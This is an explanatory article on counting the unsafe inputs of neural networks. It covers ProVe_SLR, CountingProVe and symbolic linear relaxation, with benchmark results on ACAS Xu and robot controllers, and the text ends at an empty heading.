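# Luca Marzari's work on scaling #DNN-Verification with bound propagation and parallel computing

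## Counting a network's unsafe inputs, and why it is slow

#DNN-Verification is the problem of measuring what share of a neural network's permitted inputs breaks a given safety rule. (DNN stands for deep neural network, and the # sign is the usual mark of a counting problem.) Exact answers are very expensive to compute, and in late 2023 three computer scientists at the University of Verona tried to make them cheaper. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, took two techniques that had already sped up ordinary verification, tighter limits on what a network can output and parallel checking on a graphics processor (GPU), and built them into existing counting programs. Luca Marzari was then a doctoral student of Alessandro Farinelli. They presented the work at AIRO 2023, the tenth Italian Workshop on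 Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which ran alongside the AI*IA 2023 conference in Rome.

The workshop paper builds on a longer one published earlier the same year at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) defined the problem for ordinary networks, proved that it is hard and proposed a randomized method to get around the difficulty.

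### Safety properties and the yes/no question

The networks turn one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) node then replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). In the small running example of the IJCAI paper, the input (1, 0) produces sums of 5 and −1, the ReLU nodes turn these into 5 and 0, and the last layer combines them into an output of −5. Different inputs set different nodes to zero, so the network as a whole computes a function made of linear pieces, often an enormous number of them.

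A safety property is a set of permitted inputs and a condition that the output must meet on all of them. The workshop paper's example is a mobile robot that drives toward a target without a map and senses its surroundings only through lidar, a laser range finder. The readings run from 0 (an obstacle as close as possible) to 1. One property requires that the network never choose to drive forward when the frontal readings all lie between 0.01 and 0.05, meaning that something is right in front of the robot. The permitted inputs form a box, with one interval per input.

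Ordinary verification checks whether this box contains any input on which the network chooses "forward". If the verifier finds one, the property fails and the verifier returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves there is none, the property holds over the whole box, including inputs that nobody would have thought to test. This matters for robots because a robot can do well in trial runs and still fail on some inputs. In the workshop paper, a robot generally reached its target, but a verifier found a set of readings that left it turning back and forth forever.

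### The violation rate

A yes/no verifier gives the same verdict on a network that violates a property for a tiny fraction of its inputs as on one that violates it for half of them. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard test case, consists of 45 networks. One of its properties, φ2, says that when another aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the highest. Marzari and colleagues counted 34 networks that violate φ2, and a yes/no verifier can't show which of them violate it for more of their inputs.

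Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a finer measure, the violation rate, along with a program called ProVe that computes it:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{volume of the permitted inputs that break the property}}{\text{volume of all permitted inputs}}$$

The IJCAI paper states the definition for a fine grid of inputs, where one can count the points. For continuous inputs, volume replaces the count.

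A developer could use such a number to rank the 34 failing ACAS Xu networks, or train a network to reduce it. The rate is also the chance of an error on an input drawn uniformly from the box, and the IJCAI paper offers it as an estimate of how likely a network is to misbehave in use. But a robot does not encounter all permitted lidar readings equally often, so a rate of 1% could describe a fault it encounters every day or never.

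In 2019, four years before #DNN-Verification, Baluta, Shen and colleagues counted unsafe inputs for binarized networks, whose weights take only two values (*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*). But converting an ordinary network to that form generally changes which inputs violate a property, so the converted network's count is weak evidence about the original's.

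### The exact count

The exact method searches a tree in which each node is a box of inputs, starting with the whole permitted region. It checks whether each box contains unsafe inputs, safe inputs or both. If all the inputs are unsafe, it adds the box's volume to a running total, and if all are safe, it adds nothing. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in half along one input and repeats the check on each half. Once no mixed boxes remain, the violation rate is the total divided by the volume of the region. For the running example, which has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of 0.01, the method finds 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, or 87.7%.

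The IJCAI paper uses a standard yes/no verifier to check whether a box of inputs is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The workshop paper instead uses output bounds, which are guaranteed lower and upper limits on the network's output over the box. If the bounds lie entirely in the unsafe range, the box is unsafe, and if they lie entirely outside it, the box is safe. If they include both safe and unsafe values, the program halves the box. Loose bounds can leave a safe box undecided, so the program halves it unnecessarily. The workshop paper's pseudocode adds the size of the output set to the running total, but the definition requires the volume of the input box, which the accompanying text uses.

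On continuous inputs, the halving might never end, because a slanted border between safe and unsafe inputs does not line up with the sides of any box. Corsi and colleagues therefore gave ProVe a smallest step size. In this literature, "exact" means exact down to a chosen resolution.

Yes/no verifiers search the same kind of tree, a method known as branch and bound, but they can stop at the first counterexample. Marzari and colleagues timed α-β-CROWN, a leading yes/no verifier, on φ2. It took about 8 seconds for each of three networks that violate the property, but 74 and 85 seconds for two that satisfy it, because it had to rule out the entire region. A counting algorithm always has to cover the entire region, and if there are violations, it also has to trace the border around them, which is most of the work.

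### What #P-completeness means

The yes/no problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2007) note in *From Sampling to Model Counting* that #P-complete problems are at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of problem classes that starts with NP.

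The IJCAI paper's proof translates logical formulas into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses that each join up to three true/false terms with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),$$

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A last node adds up the clauses. Its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies the formula, and the proof declares that output a violation. Every satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a program that counts violations also counts satisfying assignments, a problem that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979.

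In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari restates the theorem as #P-hardness and drops the claim of completeness. The weaker claim is safer because the translation shows only that counting violations is at least as hard as any problem in #P. The problem itself belongs to #P only when the inputs are restricted to a finite grid, because otherwise the answer is a volume rather than a number of solutions.

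### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

The workshop paper illustrates how slow the count is with a hypothetical network that has five inputs, each split twelve times. It calculates 5 × 2¹² = 20,480 nodes. At an assumed 5 seconds per node, the count would take 102,400 seconds, or about 28 hours. The thesis repeats the calculation unchanged.

The figure is far too low for the case it describes. Halving one axis twelve times gives 2¹² = 4,096 intervals, and a box needs an interval on every axis, so a full grid has (2¹²)⁵ = 2⁶⁰ boxes, roughly a billion billion. At 5 seconds each, they would take about 180 billion years. The product 5 × 2¹² counts only the slices made by cutting the region along each axis separately, without combining them. A real counter never builds the full grid, because it stops splitting large boxes as soon as it has settled them, so neither number predicts its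 running time.

The number of boxes that the counter cannot close is a better guide. Neither 2023 paper derives this number, but its growth follows from simple geometry. The border between safe and unsafe inputs in a region with k inputs is a surface of dimension k − 1 (a curve for two inputs, a sheet for three). If the region is cut into boxes of width w, the border crosses about C/w^(k−1) of them, where C depends on the extent of the surface. Halving the width multiplies the number of crossed boxes by about 2^(k−1), which is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five, and 4,096 for thirteen, the most that the workshop paper tries.

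The undecided boxes together fill a share of the region proportional to their width w, so halving the width only halves the uncertainty in the violation rate. With five inputs, reducing that uncertainty tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many boxes. Tighter output bounds let a counter decide more boxes near the border before it has to halve them, and a GPU checks many boxes at once. Both can cut the running time by a large factor, but neither changes the exponent k − 1.

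A better algorithm is also unlikely to remove the dependence on dimension in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even deciding whether an unsafe input exists needs time that grows as n^Ω(d), for n hidden neurons, d inputs and a fixed number of layers. The exponent therefore rises at least in proportion to the number of inputs. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification is intractable even for extremely narrow ReLU networks.

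### CountingProVe

The IJCAI paper's way around the expense is CountingProVe, a randomized method that counts exactly in one small box and scales the result up. It adapts an algorithm that Gomes and colleagues had designed for logical formulas. One repetition runs as follows:

1. Draw a large number of random inputs from the current box and keep those that violate the property. The experiments used 1.5 or 3 million samples.
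2. Pick one input dimension, taking the dimensions in turn, and find the median of the violations along it. Cut the box there, so that about half of the known violations fall on each side.
3. Toss a fair coin, keep one side and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the box is small enough for an exact counter, then compute the violation rate inside it.
5. Scale that rate up to the whole region.

If there were s cuts, and the i-th cut kept a fraction αᵢ of the box's volume, the estimate is

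$$\text{estimate} = 2^{\,s-\beta} \times (\text{rate in the last box}) \times \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_s .$$

The product of the α's is the last box's share of the original region. The factor 2ˢ makes up for the violations discarded at each coin toss, and the small positive number β is included to lower the estimate. After t repetitions, the program returns the smallest estimate as a lower bound on the violation rate.

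Marzari's thesis illustrates the search on a square that is 80% unsafe. Three cuts leave a box of 0.2 by 0.6, which covers 12% of the square and is labeled 82% unsafe in the drawing. Without β, the formula gives 2³ × 0.12 × 82% = 78.7%.

Choosing a side by coin toss gives the right count on average, even when the cut is uneven. In an example from Gomes and colleagues, one side holds two thirds of the solutions and the other holds one third. Doubling the count on the chosen side gives four thirds of the true count half the time and two thirds of it the other half, which averages to the true count. The same holds for a series of cuts. Wherever the cuts fall, each violation has a probability of 1/2 of remaining after each toss, and so a probability of 2⁻ˢ of remaining after all s tosses. Multiplying by 2ˢ cancels this, and the expected value of the estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate.

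Markov's inequality does the rest. It says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Here the level is the true rate R, so

$$\Pr(\text{estimate} > R) \;\le\; \frac{2^{-\beta} R}{R} = 2^{-\beta}.$$

The smallest of t independent estimates is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). The lower bound is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt). With the published settings, β = 0.02 and t = 350, βt = 7 and this probability is at least 1 − 1/128, or 99.2%. With a single repetition, the guarantee would be only 1.4%.

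This guarantee covers only the direction of the error. Poor cuts leave the bound valid and merely push it further below the truth. A large β does the same, as the IJCAI paper's tests on a network with a true rate of 55.22% show. All three settings here meet the 99% level:

| β | Repetitions (t) | Interval for the violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 min |
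| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 s |

The program computes the upper end of each interval by subtracting a lower bound on the share of safe inputs from 100%. The paper gives the whole interval the same confidence as each end. Because each bound can fail with probability 1/128, the two together guarantee only about 98.4% confidence, though the difference is small in practice.

CountingProVe was much faster than the exact counter. On a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes, the exact counter took 234 minutes to find a violation rate of 20.78%, while CountingProVe took 42 minutes to return an interval of 19.7% to 22.6%. With five inputs, the exact counter hit its 24-hour limit on all three networks tested. CountingProVe finished each in about two hours, with intervals between 3.6 and 4.8 percentage points wide. CountingProVe used ProVe and a GPU for its final counts, which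 the exact counter did not, but this explains little of the difference in time. When Marzari and colleagues ran it with the exact counter's verifier instead, the time on one five-input network rose from 150 to 185 minutes, still far below 24 hours.

On ACAS Xu, computing the intervals took about four hours per network, and they averaged 2.83 percentage points in width. They are too wide to rank the networks by safety, which was the reason for counting. The highest lower bound among the 34 networks is 2.35% and the lowest upper bound is 2.50%, so all the intervals overlap. Narrower intervals need more repetitions or better cuts. Each repetition ends with a call to an exact counter, whose speed also determines how far the program must shrink the box first.

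## How ProVe_SLR works: tighter bounds and parallel checking

An exact counter's running time depends on how many boxes it checks and how long each check takes. ProVe_SLR, the exact counter that Marzari and colleagues built for the workshop paper, keeps ProVe's tree search and parallel checking on a GPU, and tightens the output bounds with symbolic linear relaxation (SLR). Tighter bounds and parallel checking conflict to some extent, because tighter bounds take more memory per box and a GPU has little fast memory.

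Corsi and colleagues knew of SLR when they wrote ProVe in 2021, but they used plain interval arithmetic, arguing that symbolic methods "can not be easily parallelized". The 2023 program, ProVe_SLR, combines SLR with parallel checking.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to bound a network's output over a box is to run the network on intervals instead of numbers. Each node receives a range from every node before it and computes the lowest and highest weighted sums those ranges allow. A negative weight swaps the two ends of a range, and a ReLU replaces any negative end with zero. The final range contains every output the network can produce on the box, and the method needs only two numbers per node.

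It is often far too wide, though, because interval arithmetic treats the nodes as if they varied independently. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small network that steers an aircraft. Its inputs are a distance d, from 4 to 6, and an angle a, from 1 to 5. One hidden node computes 2d + 3a, which ranges from 11 to 27, and another computes d + a, which ranges from 5 to 11. The output is the first minus the second, so interval arithmetic gives it a range of 0 to 22. But the first node reaches 27 only at d = 6 and a = 5, and the second reaches 5 only at d = 4 and a = 1, so the output can never be 22. Its true range is 6 to 16.

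If outputs above 20 are unsafe, every input in this box is safe, but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it. Cutting the angle's interval in half narrows the combined range to [2, 20], which is just tight enough to prove safety. A counter would therefore have to check three boxes, the original and its two halves, instead of one.

### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal, the verifier Wang and colleagues describe in that paper, bounds each node with two linear equations in the network's inputs, one lower and one upper, instead of two numbers. The minimum and maximum of a linear equation over a box are easy to find, because each input goes to one end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient. In the steering example, both bounds on the output are (2d + 3a) − (d + a) = d + 2a, whose exact range over the box is 6 to 16.

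A ReLU's effect on a node's equation depends on the equation's sign over the box. If the equation is positive throughout, the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If it is negative throughout, the output is zero. If it can take either sign, no single linear equation describes the output, so ReluVal replaces the equation with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of u, the largest possible input to the ReLU. This step, called concretization, discards the node's dependence on the network's inputs, and later layers cannot recover it. Even so, Wang and colleagues measured 85.67% less estimation error than with plain intervals.

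A network with one input shows what concretization costs. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x+2).$$

The second ReLU's input is always positive, so it outputs x + 2. The first ReLU's input can be negative or positive. If x is negative, y is −x − 2, and if x is positive, y is −2, so the true range of y is [−2, −1]. Plain intervals bound the first ReLU between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 3, which gives [−3, 0] for y. Symbolic intervals keep the equation x + 2 but replace the first ReLU with the constant bounds 0 and 1. This bounds y between −x − 2 and −x − 1, which over the box gives [−3, 0], no tighter than plain intervals.

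### Symbolic linear relaxation

SLR keeps an equation at the undecided ReLU too. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduced it with ReluVal's successor, Neurify. Suppose that a ReLU's input lies between the equations Eq_low and Eq_up, and that its smallest and largest possible values are l < 0 and u > 0. SLR bounds the ReLU's output by

$$\text{lower: } \frac{u}{u-l}\,Eq_{low} \qquad\qquad \text{upper: } \frac{u}{u-l}\,(Eq_{up}-l).$$

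The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which lies on or above the ReLU's graph between those points. The lower bound is the parallel line through the origin. Its slope is between 0 and 1, so it never rises above the graph.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the slope is 1/2 and the bounds on the first ReLU are x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting x + 2 gives a lower bound on y of −x/2 − 2 and an upper bound of −x/2 − 3/2. Over the box, y therefore lies between −2.5 and −1.

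| Method | Bounds on ReLU(x) | Range for y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0 and 1 | [−3, 0] |
| Symbolic intervals | 0 and 1 | [−3, 0] |
| SLR | x/2 and (x + 1)/2 | [−2.5, −1] |
| True range | | [−2, −1] |

If outputs below −0.5 are unsafe, the whole box is unsafe, and SLR proves this in one check. Plain intervals can't prove it until the box is split at zero. They then give [−2, −1] on the left half and [−3, −1] on the right, which shows that both halves are unsafe.

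At a single ReLU, the SLR lines are off by at most −lu/(u − l), while concretization can be off by up to u. In the example, these limits are 0.5 and 1. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that SLR's output ranges were 51% to 56% narrower than those of naive interval arithmetic. They also added SLR to ReluVal, which halves boxes of inputs as ProVe_SLR does. With SLR, ReluVal settled 15% more cases on average within ten minutes. It still usually timed out on larger boxes, because these networks have 784 inputs and halving the range of one input at a time helps little.

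SLR is not always the tighter method. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, points out that SLR's range at a ReLU can extend outside the concretized one. In the example, the lower line falls to −0.5 at x = −1, although a ReLU cannot output a negative number. If the network's output were ReLU(x) alone, plain intervals would give [0, 1] and SLR would give [−0.5, 1]. A program can avoid this by computing both ranges and keeping the tighter bound at each end.

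SLR keeps its advantage over plain intervals as the boxes shrink. Once a box is so small that every ReLU in it is decided, the network is linear there and the symbolic bounds are exact, so only boxes that the border crosses stay undecided. Plain intervals still don't account for the dependence between nodes, so they also leave a band of boxes undecided on either side of the border. SLR improves on symbolic intervals only in boxes with undecided ReLUs, which are mostly the larger ones near the top of the tree.

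Neurify computes l and u separately for the lower and upper equations. In the workshop paper, Marzari and colleagues simplify this slightly by writing a single pair, with l from the lower equation and u from the upper. The bounds remain valid, but the upper line can be looser when the two equations differ, which they generally do after the first undecided ReLU.

### SLR and the CROWN family

Most of today's leading verifiers use bounds of the same general type, called linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA). Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) describe these methods in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. A LiRPA method replaces every nonlinear step in the network with linear bounds to get two linear functions, one below the output and one above it. CROWN, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are all LiRPA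 methods. SLR is closely related to them. According to the Neurify paper, a forerunner of CROWN, developed at the same time, used a similar relaxation.

SLR and α-CROWN differ mainly in the lower line. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound on a ReLU, and SLR always uses u/(u − l). The resulting relaxation has the smallest worst-case error at the node, which is why Wang and colleagues call it the tightest achievable, but it doesn't always give the tightest bound on the output. α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. In the example, a slope of s makes the lower bound on y equal to −(1 − s)x − 2, whose minimum over the box is −3 + s. With s = 1 the bound is −2, and the computed range matches the true one.

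SLR was already five years old in 2023, when the workshop paper called it "one of the most recent and efficient techniques" for bounding a network's output. The paper also cites β-CROWN, which is newer. Its results therefore show what a counter gains from the 2018 bounds. Optimized bounds like β-CROWN's might reduce the number of boxes further, but optimizing takes several passes through the network for each box, and a counter checks many boxes.

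### The counting algorithm

ProVe_SLR runs the exact search described earlier, with SLR supplying the output bounds for each box. For a network with a single output, it tests a box by comparing the ends of the computed range with those of the unsafe range. A robot's controller has several outputs, one score per action, and the property concerns which score is largest. ProVe therefore compares the scores' ranges. If the highest possible score for "forward" is below the lowest possible score for "left", the robot never drives forward in that box. This last step again ignores that the scores depend on the same inputs. For example, if two scores are x and x + 0.1, with x between 0 and 1, their ranges overlap even though the second score is always higher. Neurify subtracts one output's equation from the other's before computing a range, which would settle this box at once. The workshop paper describes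 ProVe_SLR's test only as a comparison of interval ends.

The published pseudocode adds the size of the output range where it should add the volume of the input box. If the program did the same, its count would be wrong. In the one-input example, the box has length 2 and SLR's output range has length 1.5, so the pseudocode would add 1.5 instead of 2. With perfect bounds it would add 1, so the violation rate would depend on how good the bounds were. The error seems to be only in the write-up, because ProVe_SLR's reported rates for three ACAS Xu networks all fall within the intervals that CountingProVe computed for them in the IJCAI paper. The pseudocode in Marzari's 2026 thesis still has the error.

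The algorithm also doesn't specify which input to cut. ReluVal picks the input that most influences the output, estimating influence by multiplying a bound on the gradient by the width of the input's interval. For a counter, a good choice could matter as much as tighter bounds, since cutting along an input that hardly affects the output doubles the number of boxes for almost no gain.

### What "exact" means

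A small example shows why an exact counter needs a smallest step size even when its bounds are perfect. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and a network that outputs x₁ − x₂, where positive outputs are unsafe. The network is linear, so SLR computes its range exactly, and the violation rate is 50%. But the border between safe and unsafe inputs runs along the diagonal of the square. After n rounds of halving both input ranges, 2ⁿ small squares still lie across the border and together cover 2⁻ⁿ of the region. Ten rounds leave 1,024 squares that cover about 0.1%, and further rounds shrink this share but never bring it to zero.

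Wang and colleagues prove that cutting each input's interval into N parts shrinks ReluVal's error in the output range in proportion to 1/N. With enough cuts, ReluVal can therefore prove a property when every output stays some distance away from the unsafe values. That distance is zero on the border of an unsafe region, so the proof does not cover the boxes there, and no finite number of cuts settles them.

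Corsi and colleagues set ProVe's smallest step size, ε, to the precision of the robot's lidar, which is sensible because the sensor cannot distinguish closer readings. Their splitting formula also leaves a small range of readings uncovered at each cut. With ε = 0.001, it splits [0, 1] into [0, 0.499] and [0.501, 1].

The pseudocode for ProVe_SLR has no precision parameter in either the workshop paper or the thesis. The program finished, so it presumably used ProVe's precision or something like it, but neither text gives the value. Elsewhere in the thesis, Marzari assumes that inputs are discrete and rounds them to three decimal places for CountingProVe. The number of decimal places can matter a great deal. On the ACAS Xu property φ2, CountingProVe's intervals were on average 64.8 percentage points wide with one decimal place, 2.83 with three and 2.2 with five.

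Reporting the volume of the undecided boxes would remove the ambiguity about how much of the region an "exact" violation rate leaves unresolved. The boxes proved unsafe give a lower bound on the rate, and adding the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

Rounding in the computer's arithmetic adds another error, usually a much smaller one. ReluVal and Neurify round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. The workshop paper does not mention this precaution when describing its GPU program.

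### Checking a whole level of the tree at once

Boxes do not depend on one another, so a program can check them in any order or at the same time. ReluVal already checked them in parallel on CPUs, with separate threads working on different branches of the tree. Some branches turned out much deeper than others, so Wang and colleagues had to write a scheduler that moved work to idle threads.

ProVe_SLR goes through the tree level by level instead. It stores all n boxes of a level in an array of size (n, k, 2), with a lower and an upper bound for each of the k inputs. A program written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, then assigns one thread to each box. Every thread runs the same network on different numbers, which suits a GPU, and no thread has to follow a deep branch on its own. The threads write their output bounds to a common list, which the program uses to decide which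 boxes to split. The halves form the next level.

This order requires storing a whole level at once. With five inputs, a box takes ten numbers, or 40 bytes, so a level with a billion boxes takes 40 GB. The graphics card in the experiments, an RTX 4070 Ti, has 12 GB. ProVe_SLR writes partial results to disk to save memory, and Marzari and colleagues give this as the main reason it still takes hours. Following one branch to its end before starting the next would need very little storage, but it would leave most of the GPU idle. Processing the undecided boxes in large batches would be a compromise.

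Memory is also tight within each check. GPU threads work in groups called blocks, and each block has a small, fast shared memory in addition to the card's large, slower one. ProVe_SLR keeps its equations in the shared memory. If the widest layer has m nodes, plain intervals take 2m numbers per box. SLR needs a coefficient for every input in each equation, which makes 2mk:

| Network | k | m | Intervals (2m) | SLR (2mk) | SLR memory per box |
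|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2 KB |
| Largest robot controller tested | 13 | 64 | 128 | 1,664 | 6.7 KB |
| Classifier for 28 × 28 images | 784 | 512 | 1,024 | 802,816 | 3.2 MB |

(The formula omits the constant term in each equation, which adds another 2m numbers.)

By default, an Nvidia GPU allows each block of threads 48 KB of shared memory, which is enough for 24 boxes with the ACAS Xu network or 7 with the robot controller. Marzari and colleagues therefore use few threads per block. But the hardware runs threads in groups of 32, so a block of seven leaves most of its group unused. The image classifier's equations don't fit in shared memory even for one box, so they would have to go into slower memory. The paper names image inputs as future work, and this design would need substantial changes to handle them.

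Parallel checking divides the running time by at most the number of boxes the GPU can process at once. The hardware fixes that number, but the number of boxes along the border grows with each halving of box width. In the same running time, even a perfect 4,096-fold speedup would make a counter's resolution only eight times finer with five inputs and twice as fine with thirteen.

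## Measured gains over exact counting and CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues ran their benchmark on a desktop PC with an Intel i5-13600KF processor and an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti graphics card, and limited each run to 24 hours. They compared ProVe_SLR with a plain exact counter that runs the same search but bounds outputs with interval arithmetic and checks one box at a time. They also compared CountingProVe with CountingProVe_SLR, the version that calls ProVe_SLR for its exact counts.

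### The seven networks

Three of the networks belong to ACAS Xu. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced property φ2, describes them as an early prototype of the system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and passes them through six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes. It then scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn) and selects the one with the lowest score.

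A network therefore violates property φ2 when it ranks "clear of conflict" last even though the intruder is distant and much slower. A violation results in a needless turn and doesn't mean that the network overlooks a collision, so the violation rates below don't measure how often aircraft would crash.

The other four networks steer a robot. Three have nine inputs (seven lidar readings, plus the heading and distance to the goal), two hidden layers of 16 nodes and three possible actions. Their property requires the robot not to drive forward when there is an obstacle close in front and free space on both sides. The last network has 13 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes and six actions. Marzari and colleagues included it to test how well the programs scale.

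ProVe_SLR took less time on each of the nine-input networks than on any of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. This property limits each lidar reading to an interval of 0.05 or less, while the heading and distance both range from 0.2 to 1, so most of the variation is in two inputs. The nine-input networks also have only 32 hidden nodes, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

| Network | Plain exact counter | ProVe_SLR | CountingProVe | CountingProVe_SLR |
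|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4.3 | none after 24 h | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | ≥ 1.32% in 2 h 4 min | ≥ 1.28% in 45 min |
| ACAS Xu 4.9 | none after 24 h | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | ≥ 0.093% in 2 h 23 min | ≥ 0.10% in 59 min |
| ACAS Xu 5.8 | none after 24 h | 2.2% in 4 h 35 min | ≥ 1.96% in 2 h 10 min | ≥ 1.76% in 51 min |
| Robot, 9 inputs, no. 1 | none after 24 h | 27.98% in 3 h 46 min | ≥ 26.47% in 2 h 17 min | ≥ 25.98% in 42 min |
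| Robot, 9 inputs, no. 2 | none after 24 h | 20.88% in 4 h 20 min | ≥ 19.73% in 2 h 31 min | ≥ 19.95% in 48 min |
| Robot, 9 inputs, no. 3 | none after 24 h | 25.62% in 3 h 12 min | ≥ 24.64% in 2 h 2 min | ≥ 24.26% in 47 min |
| Robot, 13 inputs | none after 24 h | 22.13% in 5 h 41 min | ≥ 20.99% in 3 h 21 min | ≥ 21.24% in 1 h 30 min |

(The percentages are violation rates. Those marked ≥ are lower bounds with a stated confidence above 99%.)

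### ProVe_SLR against the plain exact counter

ProVe_SLR finished on all seven networks, while the plain counter finished on none. Marzari and colleagues report time savings of about 64% for ACAS Xu and about 80% for the robot networks. The first figure comes from comparing ProVe_SLR's average of 514 minutes on ACAS Xu with the 1,440 minutes in a day. The second seems to be the average of two savings calculated the same way, 84% for the nine-input networks and 76% for the 13-input network.

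Both percentages are minimums, because nobody knows how long the plain counter would have taken. The table shows only that ProVe_SLR was at least 1.9 times as fast on ACAS Xu 4.9, its worst result, and at least 7.5 times as fast on the third robot network, its best. The real factors could be far larger. If the paper had given the share of each region that the plain counter had settled after 24 hours, readers could have guessed how much larger.

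The violation rate predicts the running time poorly. Of the three ACAS Xu networks, 4.9 has by far the fewest violations but took the longest, almost three times as long as 5.8, which has the most violations. The three networks have the same architecture and the same permitted inputs, so the difference must come from the functions they compute. This may be because 4.9 has large regions where "clear of conflict" almost gets the highest score. The counter would have to split these regions finely to prove them safe, even though they would add nothing to the violation rate.

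The exact rates also make it possible to rank these three networks, which CountingProVe's overlapping intervals did not allow. In the IJCAI paper, Marzari and colleagues had computed two-sided intervals for the same networks:

| ACAS Xu network | CountingProVe's interval (IJCAI paper) | ProVe_SLR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.15% |
| 4.3 | 1.3% to 3.61% | 1.43% |
| 5.8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.2% |

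ProVe_SLR's rates show that 4.9 has about a tenth as many violations as 4.3. They also show that the lower ends of CountingProVe's intervals were nearly right, but the upper ends were more than two percentage points too high. This is because CountingProVe derives the upper ends from the share of inputs that are safe. When about 98% of inputs are safe, underestimating that share by 2% adds about two points to the upper end, which is more than the entire violation rate of 4.3.

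Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) later computed certified bounds by a different method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, and all three rates lie within them. ProVe_SLR's times have not been checked independently, because Boetius and colleagues found the program "very computationally expensive" to run and copied its times from the workshop paper.

Several hours is still much longer than ordinary verification takes, so a developer who only needs to know whether a network can fail has no reason to count. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), yes/no verifiers typically settled an ACAS Xu question in 1 to 60 seconds.

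### CountingProVe_SLR against CountingProVe

The second comparison is more informative, because both programs finished on every network. Marzari and colleagues report average time savings of 61.4% on ACAS Xu and 61.6% on the robot networks. The times in their table give similar figures, 61.0% and 62.8%. On individual networks, CountingProVe_SLR was between 2.2 and 3.3 times as fast as CountingProVe. They call this a "slight minor improvement", but that understates a gain that brought six of the seven runs under an hour.

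A faster exact counter helps because CountingProVe can call it after fewer random cuts. In the IJCAI paper, Marzari and colleagues set most of these cuts in advance, 17 for two-input networks and 45 for larger ones, because trying to count a box that was still too big wasted time. Each cut avoided also removes a batch of random samples from each of the 350 repetitions.

In their other tests, runs with more cuts took longer. Going from 17 cuts to 22 on a two-input network lengthened the run from 34 minutes to 50, and going from 45 to 79 on a five-input network lengthened it from 121 minutes to 150. ProVe_SLR can count a larger box in the same time, so CountingProVe_SLR can stop cutting earlier. The workshop paper gives this as the reason for the gain, but it doesn't report how many cuts either version made. Some of the saving could also come from faster final counts.

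CountingProVe_SLR's bounds are no tighter overall than the original's. They are closer to the exact rate on three networks (ACAS Xu 4.9, the second robot network and the one with 13 inputs) and further from it on four. The two versions' bounds never differ by more than half a percentage point. The results show no trend towards higher lower bounds with fewer coin tosses, although in principle fewer tosses should raise the bound a little by making the estimates less variable. Relative to the exact rate, both versions do worst on ACAS Xu 4.9, where their bounds account for only about two thirds of the violations.

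### Full counts and lower bounds

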